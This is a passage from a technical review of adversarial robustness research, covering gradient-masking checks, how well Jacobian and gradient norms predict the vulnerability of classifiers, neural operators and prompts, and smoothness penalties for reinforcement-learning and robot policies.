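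The perturbations transferred from the supervised network give equally direct evidence, because they used the same ℓ2 budget of 7 and cut the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy to 8.3%. The perturbations PGD made on the reinforcement-learning network left the supervised network with 48.5% accuracy, so PGD had found poor ones. Zou and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning disrupts the search for harmful perturbations without removing them.

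The AutoAttack comparison is harder to interpret. Its budget is also given as 7, yet it left the supervised network with more accuracy than plain PGD did. That 7 may have been an ℓ∞ limit of seven grey levels. If so, the advantage disappeared partly because the norm changed, not only because the attack was stronger.

Unstable directions may not be the full explanation. ℓ∞ PGD follows the signs of the same gradients, so constant reversals should hinder it too. Zou and colleagues suggest that taking signs makes the attack less sensitive to this instability. Saturation is another possibility. A sign step is the same size however small the gradient is, but an ℓ2 step divides the gradient by its length, and software often sets a minimum for the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. A tiny gradient then produces a tiny step. The average gradient length of 1.95 doesn't rule this out, because a minority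 of misclassified images with large gradients could dominate the average. An ℓ2 attack on the logit gaps would help separate the two explanations.

The supervised networks also show signs of masking. An ordinary ResNet-18 kept 46.1% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD with a budget of 7, which Zou and colleagues attribute to smoother representations. But the undefended ResNet-18 of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fell to 0.0% at eight grey levels, a much smaller perturbation, so PGD probably failed on the first network too.

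Results were similar on two other datasets. Under ℓ2 PGD, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 2.5% to 13.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 5.7% to 18.0% on ImageNet-100. But under AutoAttack, the reinforcement-learning networks were slightly less accurate than the supervised ones on both datasets.

Adding adversarial training to reinforcement learning produced a more convincing gain on CIFAR-10, since the gain appeared under every attack in the table. Zou and colleagues argue that adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the images, while reinforcement learning makes the remaining weaknesses harder to find. But the reinforcement-learning networks trained for 2,000 epochs and the supervised ones for 100, so longer training might explain some of the gain. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, the advantage under Square Attack was only about one point, and clean accuracy was 7 and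 12 points lower, respectively.

The experiment shows that training by policy gradient can produce a network that looks robust under PGD but isn't. These networks classify single images, so the experiment doesn't measure masking in agents that play games or control robots.

### Checks for masking

Several additional tests can expose masking. Most come from the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed or from the corrections above.

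| Check | Result that points to masking | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Attack each gap between logits or Q-values, instead of the loss | Accuracy falls | The loss had saturated, or its gradient favoured the wrong rival |
| Use an attack that needs no gradients | It finds perturbations that PGD missed | The gradients are flat or misleading |
| Transfer perturbations from another network | They do more harm than PGD on the network itself | Harmful perturbations exist, but the network's gradients don't lead to them |
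| Use more steps and random starts | Accuracy keeps falling | The first attack had not finished, or was stuck |
| Increase the budget, eventually without limit | Accuracy barely falls, or never reaches zero | The attack is stuck |
| Average the gradient over repeated runs of a randomised network | Accuracy falls | Noise was hiding the direction |

Measured accuracy under attack can depend heavily on the number of attack steps. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a network with unusually strong weight decay. The network kept 7.11% accuracy under five-step PGD, compared with 0.12% for one without regularisation, but fell below 0.1% with 100 steps.

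An attacker with no limit can turn any image plain grey, so if accuracy barely falls as the budget grows, the attack is probably missing a weakness. Gomes tested a published defence whose accuracy under PGD fell only from 73.5% to 70.0% when the budget doubled from 8 to 16 grey levels. AutoAttack cut its accuracy to 39% at 8 grey levels. For another defence, the same doubling cut accuracy under PGD from 59% to 33%, and AutoAttack at 8 grey levels left 57%. The accuracy of Zou and colleagues' network also fell only slightly, from 71.2% to 69.1%, as the ℓ2 budget rose from 0.5 to 2.

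Passing one of these checks is only weak evidence that a network's gradients aren't masked. Gomes also tested a network from another project, trained with a limit on the size of its weight updates. Its accuracy was 41% under a gradient-free attack and 11.5% under PGD. That comparison gave no sign of masking, but accuracy fell to 0% under AutoAttack. Gradient-free attacks can be weak, especially with thousands of inputs.

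Checking for all five of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs isn't enough either, and they said the signs might not cover every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights and shows none of the signs. In one experiment on 100 ImageNet classes, the noise raised accuracy under PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 noise samples, accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the network without noise.

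*Guidance Through Surrogate* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2022) found a similar problem with label smoothing, which trains a network towards less than full confidence in the correct label. Combining label smoothing with one-step adversarial training from a large random start raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to about 75% without making the network robust. Published defences that use label smoothing generally passed the usual checks, but the paper exposed their weakness by using a second, unmasked network to guide the attack on the defended one. A second network can therefore help an attack even when perturbations copied from it fail, because it can supply a better starting direction.

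Masking also affects robustness estimates that involve no attack. CLEVER scores, for example, rely on sampled gradients, so they can overstate robustness if the samples miss the places where the gradient is large.

Certificates avoid this problem because they don't depend on finding an attack. Lee and Chandrakasan compared attacks with a certificate on a CIFAR-10 network trained to be provably robust to perturbations of up to eight grey levels. PGD left the network with 23.49% accuracy, and the corrected attack left it with 22.86%. The certificate guaranteed at least 22.40%, so masking could be hiding weaknesses from the corrected attack in fewer than half a percent of the images.

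## How well do Jacobian norms predict which models and inputs are vulnerable?

Gradient norms are good at ranking networks by vulnerability when the networks share a design and the perturbations are very small. The ranking becomes less reliable as the perturbations grow, and it can reverse between networks that were trained differently. Researchers also use these norms to rank the inputs to a single network and to find the most influential input coordinates. A norm that works for one of these purposes may fail for another.

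### Ranking networks of one design

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers that all had the same six convolutional layers and differed only in their training. They used penalties on the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient, one-step adversarial training, seven-step PGD training and the cross-Lipschitz penalty, each at several strengths. They then attacked every network with PGD, allowing changes of up to 0.5% of the pixel range (about 1.3 grey levels), and measured the share of images whose predicted class changed.

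When they plotted this share against each network's average loss-gradient norm, the points for all the training methods lay close to a single curve. They called the relation "near functional" but gave no correlation coefficient. The relation also held for other attacks. On ten networks trained with a gradient penalty, FGSM, DeepFool and several ℓ2 attacks succeeded at different rates, but each attack's success rate rose almost linearly with the gradient norm. The choice of norm made little difference, because the average ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms were nearly proportional across the networks.

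The loss gradient has an advantage over the raw Jacobian here because it carries some information about the gaps. It weights each gap's gradient by the rival class's probability, so it tends to be largest for images near a decision boundary. The networks also shared an architecture, dataset and loss, which probably kept their confidence similar. Otherwise, differences in logit scale could have distorted the ranking.

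Gradient norms predicted vulnerability less well in comparisons at larger attack budgets. The two robust Swin Transformers of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues had the same average loss-gradient length but different accuracy under attacks of four grey levels. In the comparison by Le and colleagues, the network with smaller loss gradients was much less robust.

Even at very small budgets, the gradient can rank networks correctly and still give a wrong estimate of the damage. In a second experiment, with a budget of 0.08% of the pixel range, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients at clean images were on average half as large as those between the clean and attacked images. The linear estimate would therefore have missed about half of the rise in the loss.

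### Why vulnerability grows with image size

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that an attack on a linear model changes its score by εmn, where m is the average weight and n is the number of inputs. This suggests that vulnerability grows in proportion to n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that m is not constant, because standard initialisation gives units with more inputs smaller weights to keep signals about the same size from layer to layer. A unit connected to all n inputs has a typical weight of about 1/√n, so the attack's effect is about ε × n × 1/√n = ε√n.

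They proved that the same growth occurs in deep rectifier networks with random initial weights. The slope of a logit with respect to one input is the sum, over all active paths from that input to the logit, of the product of each path's weights. Wider layers have more paths but smaller weights, and the two effects cancel exactly on average, so the mean squared slope is 1/d regardless of the number or width of the layers. The logit's gradient therefore has an ℓ2 norm of about 1 at any image size, while its ℓ1 norm grows as √d. Doubling an image's height and width quadruples d and doubles the first-order effect of an ℓ∞ attack.

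The theorem covers fully connected and convolutional layers but not residual connections. Average pooling, which replaces a block of units with their mean, is an exception to the growth because its fixed weights are smaller than the random ones. After training, networks with average pooling were more robust than networks that shrank the image in other ways, but their gradients were about ten times as large as the theorem predicted.

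To test the growth in trained networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, then trained networks with the same number of weights at each size. The average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient grew in proportion to √d and vulnerability grew with it, although accuracy on clean images did not change. A network that averaged each block of copied pixels would be exactly as robust as one trained on the small images, so the extra vulnerability must come from the networks that training produces, not from the images. PGD training weakened the growth and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

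Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (June 2026) ran a larger test in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They shrank large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side, so the larger versions contained real detail. Their 192 networks covered four architectures, three datasets and four training conditions: ordinary training, adversarial training and two methods of cleaning the input. For each network, they found the mean squared change per input value at which an attack succeeded on 90% of correctly classified images.

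The required change generally fell as resolution rose. If the gaps and the ℓ2 norms of their gradients don't depend on image size, the first-order ℓ2 radius stays constant. The same total perturbation is then spread over more pixels, so the root-mean-square change per input value should fall in inverse proportion to the side length, or by a factor of 6.25 from 64 to 400 pixels. The table compares this prediction with results from two of the networks trained on photographs of vegetable seeds.

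| Network | Change needed at 64 pixels | Change needed at 400 pixels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet, adversarial training | 6.6 grey levels | 1.2 grey levels | 5.5 |
| CLIP image encoder, ordinary training | 0.34 grey levels | 0.11 grey levels | 3.2 |

Both fell somewhat less than the calculation predicts. CLIP's result fell even though the model resizes every image to 224 pixels per side before its encoder, which keeps the encoder's input size the same at every resolution. A larger original image still gives the attacker more directions to choose from, and Fawzi and colleagues had already found that an attacker with fewer directions needs a larger perturbation.

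Some theorems instead attribute the trend to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, where adversarial examples become unavoidable for any classifier if the images of each class are spread widely through the input space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that each class occupies and found that it shrinks at least exponentially as dimension grows. Putting their estimates into one theorem's lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example gave a negative number, which makes the bound uninformative. They leave the cause of the trend open. Their results support the growth in vulnerability, but their robustness measures don't include gradient norms, so the study doesn't test whether gradients explain it.

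### Training images give too low a reading

In the enlarged CIFAR-10 experiment, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also compared gradients on training and test images. After about 50 epochs, the average gradient norm on the training images fell steadily and stopped depending on image size, even without robust training. On the test images, the norm rose with further training and still scaled with √d. Someone who measured only the training images would have concluded that the networks were becoming more robust when they were becoming less robust.

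The change was also hard to detect from accuracy. Without strong PGD training, test error kept falling while cross-entropy loss on the test images rose, and vulnerability rose with that loss. Stopping training at the lowest test loss gave a more robust but slightly less accurate network.

The same problem could affect policies trained with a gradient penalty on recorded states, such as A2PD's students. A norm measured at those states would probably understate the policy's vulnerability in new games.

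### Ranking the inputs to one network

Within one network, the scale of the scores is fixed but the gap varies between inputs, so the first-order radius should rank inputs better than the gap or the gradient alone.

CLEVER, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), improves on the radius by using gradients around the input as well as the gradient at the input. It samples batches of random points from the surrounding region, records the largest gradient norm of the gap in each batch, and uses extreme-value statistics to estimate the largest norm in the whole region. The score is the gap divided by this estimate, which replaces the proven limit in Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee.

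Goodfellow objected later in 2018 that an estimated lower bound isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound, and that gradient masking can make the score far too high. For example, if a network first rounds its input to a few levels, its gradient is zero at almost every point, so sampling finds only flat regions even if a tiny perturbation pushes a pixel across a rounding threshold and changes the decision. Weng and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* by using a smooth substitute for such steps when computing gradients, as Athalye and colleagues had done in their attacks. This handles a known processing step that has no useful derivative, but Goodfellow's first objection still stands because the score is still not a guarantee.

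In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024), Ngnawé and colleagues took the opposite approach and ranked images by logit gap alone. They call a network margin-consistent if ranking images by logit gap gives the same order as ranking them by distance to the decision boundary. Many adversarially trained CIFAR classifiers came close to this, so a small gap was a good sign of a fragile decision. For less consistent networks, they trained a small model to predict a better score from the network's internal features. In a margin-consistent network, the gradient adds little to the ranking because it either varies little or varies together with the gap. There is no reason to expect margin consistency in ordinary networks or Q-networks.

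### Neural operators at four budgets

In *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, Sun (2026) measured how the relation changes with the budget. A neural operator is a network that approximates the solution of a differential equation, such as the later state of a fluid given its initial state, faster than a numerical solver. When an attacker changes the initial state, the correct solution changes too, so a large change in the network's output is not necessarily an error. Sun therefore defined damage as the rise in the squared difference between the network's output and the solver's output for the same perturbed input.

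He compared this damage with three measures at the clean input. Two of them use e, the vector of differences between the network's and the solver's outputs, and J, the Jacobian of e. The first measure is the length of Jᵀe, which is the gradient of half the squared error. It takes the least compute because it needs only one backward pass. The second is the spectral norm of J. The third is the spectral norm of the network's own Jacobian, which does not involve the solver.

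The first two can disagree. If the errors are linear in the perturbation δ, half the squared error rises by

e · Jδ + ½‖Jδ‖²

Suppose the error vector is e = (1, 0), and a perturbation of length ε can change the first error by ε or the second by 10ε. The gradient of half the squared error has length 1 and points in the direction of the first option, while the Jacobian's spectral norm is 10 and corresponds to the second. At ε = 0.01, the first option raises half the squared error by 0.010 and the second by 0.005. At ε = 0.1, the first raises it by 0.105 and the second by 0.5. The more harmful option is therefore the one along the gradient when ε is small, but the one corresponding to the spectral norm when ε is large.

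The table gives Sun's correlations for one network trained on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. He attacked the same 20 inputs at four ℓ2 budgets.

| Budget | Gradient of half the squared error | Spectral norm of the error's Jacobian | Spectral norm of the network's Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| 32 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

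As in the example, the gradient predicts vulnerability better at small budgets, while the spectral norm of the error's Jacobian does better than the gradient at larger ones. The network's own Jacobian does best at the two largest budgets, though the reason is less clear.

With only 20 inputs, a single one can strongly affect the correlations. One input had the highest value on all three measures and suffered the most damage at every budget. Without it, the gradient's correlation is 0.81 at the smallest budget and 0.33 at the largest, while the correlation for the network's own Jacobian is 0.35 at the smallest and 0.64 at the largest. The gradient is still the better predictor at the smallest budget and the Jacobian at the largest, but both are much weaker at their worst budgets than in the table.

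The linear estimate can be inaccurate even when the correlation is high. Sun's values imply that at a budget of 8, the squared error rose by between 1.2 and 4.5 times the amount the gradient predicted. The correlation was still high because inputs with larger gradients tended to have larger increases in error.

How well the network's own Jacobian predicts damage depends on the task, as results on two other equations show. For Burgers' equation, a simple model of waves that steepen into shocks, Sun pooled 25 inputs across six networks and correlated the logarithms. At the smallest budget, the gradient's correlation with damage was 0.997, while that of the network's own Jacobian was −0.27. At the largest budget, they were 0.60 and 0.02. For Darcy flow, the seepage of fluid through a porous material, the gradient's correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.60, and the correlation for the network's own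 Jacobian was negative at every budget.

The spectral norm of the error's Jacobian even put the most and least vulnerable Darcy networks in the wrong order. The network without adversarial training had the smallest norm (0.0013) but suffered the most damage, while the network Sun trained on attacks against the network–solver difference had the largest norm (0.0024) and suffered the least. Sun measured norms and damage on different sets of inputs, but that seems unlikely to explain a sixfold difference in damage.

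Sun's objection to the network's own Jacobian doesn't apply to an attack on a policy's observations. The attack doesn't change the true state, so the correct action stays the same, and any change in the policy's action is due to the attack.

### Finding the sensitive coordinates

When an attacker can change only a few inputs, the ones that matter most are, to first order, those whose columns in the Jacobian have the largest norms.

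*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well Jacobian norms predict vulnerability in four networks. The networks predict pressure and velocity throughout a heat exchanger of a kind relevant to nuclear plants. Each network's 102 inputs are the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid and 100 values for the heat flowing through the wall. All four had errors of 1.3% to 1.5% on ordinary test data.

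The attack combined and selected candidate perturbations over many rounds, without using gradients. It changed at most 1, 3, 5 or 10 inputs and kept every value within the plant's normal operating range. It counted as successful if the predictions were off by more than 30%.

Roy and colleagues summarise how the sensitivity is distributed with an effective number of inputs. If sᵢ is the length of column i, this number is

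(Σ sᵢ)² / Σ sᵢ²

The effective number of inputs equals 1 if a single input has all the influence and 102 if every input has the same influence. The table lists it with the average column length and the attack's success rate. The estimated effect is a first-order calculation from the effective number and the average column length. It assumes that the sensitivity is equal across the effective number of inputs and zero elsewhere, and that the effects of several inputs add up. For S-DeepONet, the column lengths total 102 × 0.0008 = 0.082. Dividing by 4.35 effective inputs gives 0.019 per input, or 0.056 for three. The table gives lengths and effects in thousandths.

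| Network | Effective inputs | Mean column length | Estimated effect of 1, 3 and 10 inputs | Success with 1, 3 and 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 1.02 | 0.3 | 30, 31, 31 | 24.5%, 25.2%, 29.6% |
| S-DeepONet | 4.35 | 0.8 | 19, 56, 82 | 17.1%, 94.5%, 100% |
| MIMONet | 31.9 | 2.3 | 7, 22, 73 | 9.4%, 13.1%, 36.1% |
| NOMAD | 31.3 | 2.2 | 7, 21, 72 | 8.6%, 22.6%, 62.3% |

The mean column length alone ranks the models' vulnerability poorly. It is nearly three times as large for MIMONet as for S-DeepONet, yet changing three inputs succeeded seven times as often against S-DeepONet. The Frobenius norm is hardly better, because it is roughly 0.039 for S-DeepONet and 0.042 for MIMONet, which would suggest that they are about equally vulnerable.

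Taking into account how sensitivity is distributed across inputs ranks the networks by vulnerability almost correctly, however many inputs are attacked. It also explains why POD-DeepONet is the easiest network to attack through one input but the hardest through ten: nearly all its sensitivity is in one input, so changing others adds almost nothing. The estimate doesn't distinguish MIMONet from NOMAD, whose success rates at ten inputs differ by 26 percentage points. Roy and colleagues attribute this gap to NOMAD's design, which multiplies internal signals and so may amplify coordinated changes, an effect that a first-order estimate leaves out.

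They also measured the correlation between the length of an input's column and how often the attack chose that input. It was 0.99 for S-DeepONet, 0.57 for NOMAD, 0.50 for MIMONet and −0.47 for POD-DeepONet. The negative value is misleading because it covers only the 100 heat values, which have almost no effect on that network. When the attack could change only one input, every success against POD-DeepONet came from changing the fluid's speed or temperature. When it could change more, it appears to have chosen the additional inputs at random.

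These success rates may overstate the networks' errors. The paper describes the damage as a difference from the clean prediction, but some attacks raised the speed of the incoming fluid from 4.5 to 4.8 metres per second, which should change the flow. By Sun's definition, part of the difference could be a correct response. This affects conclusions about safety more than conclusions about the Jacobian, which also measures the change in the prediction.

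For an Atari policy, the same reasoning suggests that the distribution of sensitivity across pixels matters for attacks that change a few of them, such as the one that drew a fake ball in Pong. The total sensitivity over all pixels matters more when the attacker can change the whole screen.

### Rewording a prompt

Liu and Chu (2026) applied the expansion to language models in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*. They asked why two prompts with the same meaning can lead to different answers. A prompt is a sequence of discrete tokens, so they expanded around its hidden state instead, the vector of numbers that represents the prompt inside the network at a given layer. If h₀ and h₁ are the hidden states of two prompts, then to first order

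|log p(h₁) − log p(h₀)| ≤ ‖∇log p(h₀)‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖

where p is the probability of the correct next token. This is the ℓ2 formula from before, with the distance between the prompts as the budget.

Liu and Chu tested 11 models with up to about 4 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 series. Each model answered 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets, in 12 wordings. For each model, they averaged the right-hand side over its layers and compared the result with PromptSensiScore, which measures how often rewording changes whether an answer is correct. Within each series, models with higher averages had higher scores. They don't report a correlation coefficient in the text, and each series has only two or three models, so this is weak evidence for ranking language models in general.

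The more basic problem is that the expansion requires the hidden states to be close, while Liu and Chu's main finding is that the network moves them apart. In Llama 3.2 3B, the hidden states of equivalent prompts started close together but were about 70 apart in the later layers. Liu and Chu justify dropping the truncation error by saying that the prompts are close in meaning, but without a limit on that error, the right-hand side is not an upper bound on the actual difference. They acknowledge that a first-order expansion may be inaccurate for such complex functions and plan to add second-order terms.

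They also tried to show that the distance causes the sensitivity. While the model processed one prompt, they replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the one from the other prompt. In Qwen1.5 4B, the log-probabilities differed by 2.49 on average without the replacement, a factor of 12 in probability. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through the network reduced the difference to 1.66, and doing so three quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73. This shows that the hidden state carries much of the effect of the wording. But the replacement removes every difference between the two states, so it doesn't test whether distance times gradient predicts the size of the effect.

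### The measured relations

The table lists the main results. All the correlations are Pearson coefficients, and an arrow runs from the smallest budget to the largest.

| What the study ranked | What it held fixed | Measure | Budget | Strength of the relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 networks (Simon-Gabriel and colleagues) | Architecture and data | Mean ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient | ℓ∞, 1.3 grey levels | Nearly one curve; no coefficient |
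| Networks for different image sizes (Simon-Gabriel and colleagues) | Image content and number of weights | Mean ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient | ℓ∞, 0.2 grey levels | Norm grows as √d, and vulnerability grows with it |
| Images (Ngnawé and colleagues) | One adversarially trained network at a time | Logit gap, without a gradient | Distance to the decision boundary | Strong in most networks tested |
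| Navier–Stokes inputs (Sun) | One network | ℓ2 norm of the error gradient | ℓ2, 8 to 64 | 0.90 → 0.63 |
| Navier–Stokes inputs (Sun) | One network | Spectral norm of the network's Jacobian | ℓ2, 8 to 64 | 0.69 → 0.80 |
| Burgers inputs, pooled over six networks (Sun) | Equation | Spectral norm of the network's Jacobian | ℓ2, 0.005 to 0.4 | −0.27 → 0.02 |
| Input coordinates (Roy and colleagues) | One network at a time | ℓ2 length of each Jacobian column | 1 to 10 inputs changed | 0.99, 0.57, 0.50 and −0.47 in four networks |
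| Language models (Liu and Chu) | Model series | ℓ2 gradient norm × distance between prompts | Changes of wording, with no set limit | Positive; no coefficient |

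## What have Jacobian and smoothness penalties achieved in other policies?

Penalties that limit how strongly a policy reacts to its input have made simulated characters move more smoothly and helped robots cope with noisy or cluttered observations. Some have also preserved much of a policy's reward under attack, though many of the experiments didn't include an attacker. Success at one of these goals is weak evidence of success at the others. Smooth motion only requires the policy to ignore fluctuations that occur in normal operation. The effects of random noise mostly cancel across inputs, whereas an attacker picks the perturbation that does the most harm.

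### The worst change within a budget

Zhang and colleagues train a policy to keep its action probabilities nearly constant wherever an attacker might move the observation. At each visited state s, their regulariser is

max D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

where the maximum is over all observations ŝ within the budget, and D measures how much two probability distributions differ. They derived it from a bound on the reward that an attack can remove.

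Robot policies often output the mean μ(s) of a Gaussian distribution and draw the action from around that mean. For these policies, D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the Gaussian has the same standard deviation σ in every state and for every part of the action, the KL divergence is

‖μ(ŝ) − μ(s)‖² / (2σ²)

The regulariser is then the largest squared shift in the mean action, relative to the policy's own randomness.

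SA-DQN, the version for Atari, penalises the policy based on the gaps between Q-values. The penalty applies unless the originally chosen action's Q-value stays above every other action's by a set margin, even at the worst observation within the perturbation budget. A change that shifts all the Q-values equally does not affect the penalty.

Zhang and colleagues found that simply adding attacked states to the training data made training unstable or gave little protection against strong attacks. An earlier Pong agent trained this way improved its score under attack only from −21 to −5. SA-DQN scored about 20 in the PGD tests described earlier, but those tests used different attacks.

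They also designed two attacks that don't rely on the agent's own value estimates. The maximal action difference attack searches for the perturbation that changes the action most, the same change that the regulariser limits. The robust Sarsa attack first trains a separate Q-network for the policy under attack. Both attacks therefore adapt to the defended policy.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2020) introduced a similar penalty, SR²L, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, mainly to help agents learn from less data. They reasoned that physical systems usually change smoothly, so similar states should call for similar actions. SR²L also penalizes the worst change that an allowed disturbance can cause, but it measures that change by averaging the KL divergence in both directions, or by the squared change in the action if the policy is deterministic. They tested robustness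 to random and adversarial disturbances as a secondary benefit.

One version of SR²L penalises changes in the Q-value of the chosen action rather than changes in the policy. This is less direct, because it also penalises changes in Q-value that are the same for every action.

### How a clean-state gradient penalty differs

For small budgets, the two approaches nearly coincide. With the Gaussian policy above and an ℓ2 budget, the largest KL divergence is approximately

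ε²‖J‖² / (2σ²)

where ‖J‖ is the spectral norm of the policy's Jacobian. Penalising the worst change is then almost the same as penalising the squared spectral norm at the clean state.

A gradient penalty and a penalty on the worst squared change in output differ when the linear approximation's truncation error matters. Suppose a policy's output is max(0, 10x − 0.5). At x = 0 its slope is zero, so the gradient penalty is zero and doesn't change the policy. But a perturbation of 0.1 can raise the output to 0.5, so with that budget the penalty on the worst squared change is 0.25.

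The drawback is that training must find the worst observation at every step. A gradient search can't start from the clean state, because the KL divergence is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero. A search from a random point can still miss the worst case, and training may then produce a policy that resists only that search, just as some classifiers learned to resist only FGSM. Convex relaxation avoids the search by computing guaranteed bounds on the network's outputs for every perturbation within the budget, but these bounds can greatly overstate the true change.

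### Smooth motion

Reinforcement learning often produces jerky control because rapid changes in the motor commands can earn slightly more reward. The usual remedy is to subtract reward when successive actions differ, but the right weight for this penalty varies from task to task. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (Xie, Karol and Hodgins, 2026) instead penalises the squared Frobenius norm of the policy's Jacobian at the states the policy visits, using the same weight for every task.

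With an ordinary network, the penalty made each training iteration take about 1.5 times as long and almost doubled the number of iterations needed, so training took roughly three times as long. A Linear Policy Net avoided most of this slowdown. Its neural network takes only the reference motion that the character should imitate as input, and outputs a matrix K and an offset. The action is K times the character's state, plus the offset and the reference joint angles. The Jacobian of the action with respect to the state is therefore K, so the penalty needs no second derivatives.

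This design also removes the truncation error, because at a given moment in the motion the action is exactly linear in the character's state. The largest change in the action that a state perturbation of ℓ2 norm at most ε can cause is therefore exactly ε times the spectral norm of K. Xie and colleagues didn't use this property to test attacks, and it doesn't cover what happens after a changed action leads to a different state.

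The table shows how much of the control signal's energy was above 10 Hz, roughly the limit of human movement control. Lower values mean smoother control.

| Training | Walking | Backflip | Table-tennis footwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothness term | 8.8% | 26.6% | 27.1% |
| Reward penalty on action changes, weight 0.1 | 5.5% | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| Reward penalty on action changes, weight 1 | 1.5% | Failed to learn | 0.5% |
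| Log-probability gradient penalty | 9.5% | 33.5% | 21.0% |
| Jacobian penalty, ordinary network | 2.1% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| Jacobian penalty, Linear Policy Net | 0.9% | 8.7% | 1.3% |

The Jacobian penalty worked on all three tasks without retuning. It was less effective for the Linear Policy Net's backflip, perhaps because the character's state changes so quickly that even a policy with a small Jacobian must change its actions quickly.

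The log-probability penalty may have performed poorly because its weight was too small. The method, Lipschitz-constrained policies (LCP), penalises the gradient of the sampled action's log-probability. For a Gaussian policy, that gradient depends on the Jacobian only in the direction in which random exploration moved the action. In Xie and colleagues' formulation, the penalty averages σ²‖J‖F², with σ² = 0.01. They gave it the same weight as the full Jacobian penalty, so it was about 100 times weaker on average. A larger weight might have made the motion much smoother.

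### Which nearby states should count?

Even a well-tuned gradient penalty controls only an extremely small neighbourhood. In *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026) found that LCP produced jittery control when they added Gaussian noise to the observations of a double pendulum, which they attribute to how small this neighbourhood is.

L2C2-v2 penalizes differences between the policy's action probabilities at a state and at a random point nearby. The sampling range for each input depends on how much that input changes between the state and the next. The original L2C2 used the same range but had little effect, partly because it averaged the penalty over all the sampled points. L2C2-v2 gives more weight to the largest differences, which brings it closer to a worst-case penalty.

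The original method was also meant to give more weight to points close to the state, but with many inputs, hardly any points are close. It measured distance by the input that moved furthest relative to its range, and with 50 inputs that distance averages 50/51, or 98%, of the maximum. L2C2-v2 rescales the distance to restore the intended weighting.

L2C2-v2 made control smoother in all six combinations of three simulated tasks and two learning algorithms, and raised reward in five. On a real four-legged robot, it reduced joint movement and energy use without significantly worsening speed tracking. The robot also stayed upright during sudden sideways commands that made the unpenalised version fall. Those commands test stability, but they change the robot's task and are not attacks on its observations.

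In *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, Kwak and Hwang (2026) treat two states as similar if both could follow the same previous state. They train the policy to act as it would on average across those similar states. When they fine-tuned a policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, its average return rose from 3,330 to 3,478, and their measure of rapid oscillation fell from 0.857 to 0.712.

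This choice suits ordinary control because it concentrates on states the robot may reach. It is less suitable for resisting attacks, since an attacker can alter sensor readings in combinations that normal physics would never produce.

### RobustVLA and noisy camera images

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, fine-tuned such a model by reinforcement learning with the penalty

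min(‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖², G)

where G is a fixed maximum. They compute it at states the robot visited while training under noise. A second penalty limits how much each training update changes the model's mean actions.

Their justification for using the log-probability is incomplete. They argue that the gradient of log π is at least as large as the gradient of π because π can't exceed 1. That is true for probabilities of discrete actions, but a continuous action has a probability density, which can exceed 1. A one-dimensional Gaussian with σ = 0.1, for example, has a maximum density of about 4. The penalty can still be useful, because for a Gaussian policy with fixed σ, the penalty's average before the limit G is applied is ‖J‖F²/σ². If training can change σ, though, it can also reduce the penalty by making the policy's actions more random.

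The limit G is also a problem for worst-case robustness. Once the squared gradient exceeds G, the penalty is constant and no longer drives the gradient down. The penalty may therefore have no effect in the states where the policy is most sensitive.

The table gives success rates on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. OpenVLA-OFT learned only from demonstrations. RIPT-VLA also used reinforcement learning, but without robustness penalties. The curriculum raises or lowers the training noise according to the robot's success rate.

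| Test | OpenVLA-OFT | RIPT-VLA | RobustVLA | RobustVLA with curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of image corruption, average | 80.6% | 80.8% | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Three levels of action noise, average | 53.5% | 50.5% | 54.8% | 54.7% |
| Rotated images and action noise together | 69.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% | 82.1% |

The gain over RIPT-VLA on corrupted images is only 1.7 percentage points. In the combined test, the two penalties added half a point without the curriculum, and the curriculum added another 3.4 points. Removing either penalty lowered success in a separate test, so both probably help, but the curriculum, which changes the noise during training, seems to matter more.

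The image corruptions were shifts, rotations, colour changes and missing or covered areas. Rotating an image can change many pixels by large amounts, so a gradient at the original image predicts the effect poorly. None of the tests included a search for the corruption that would harm the robot most.

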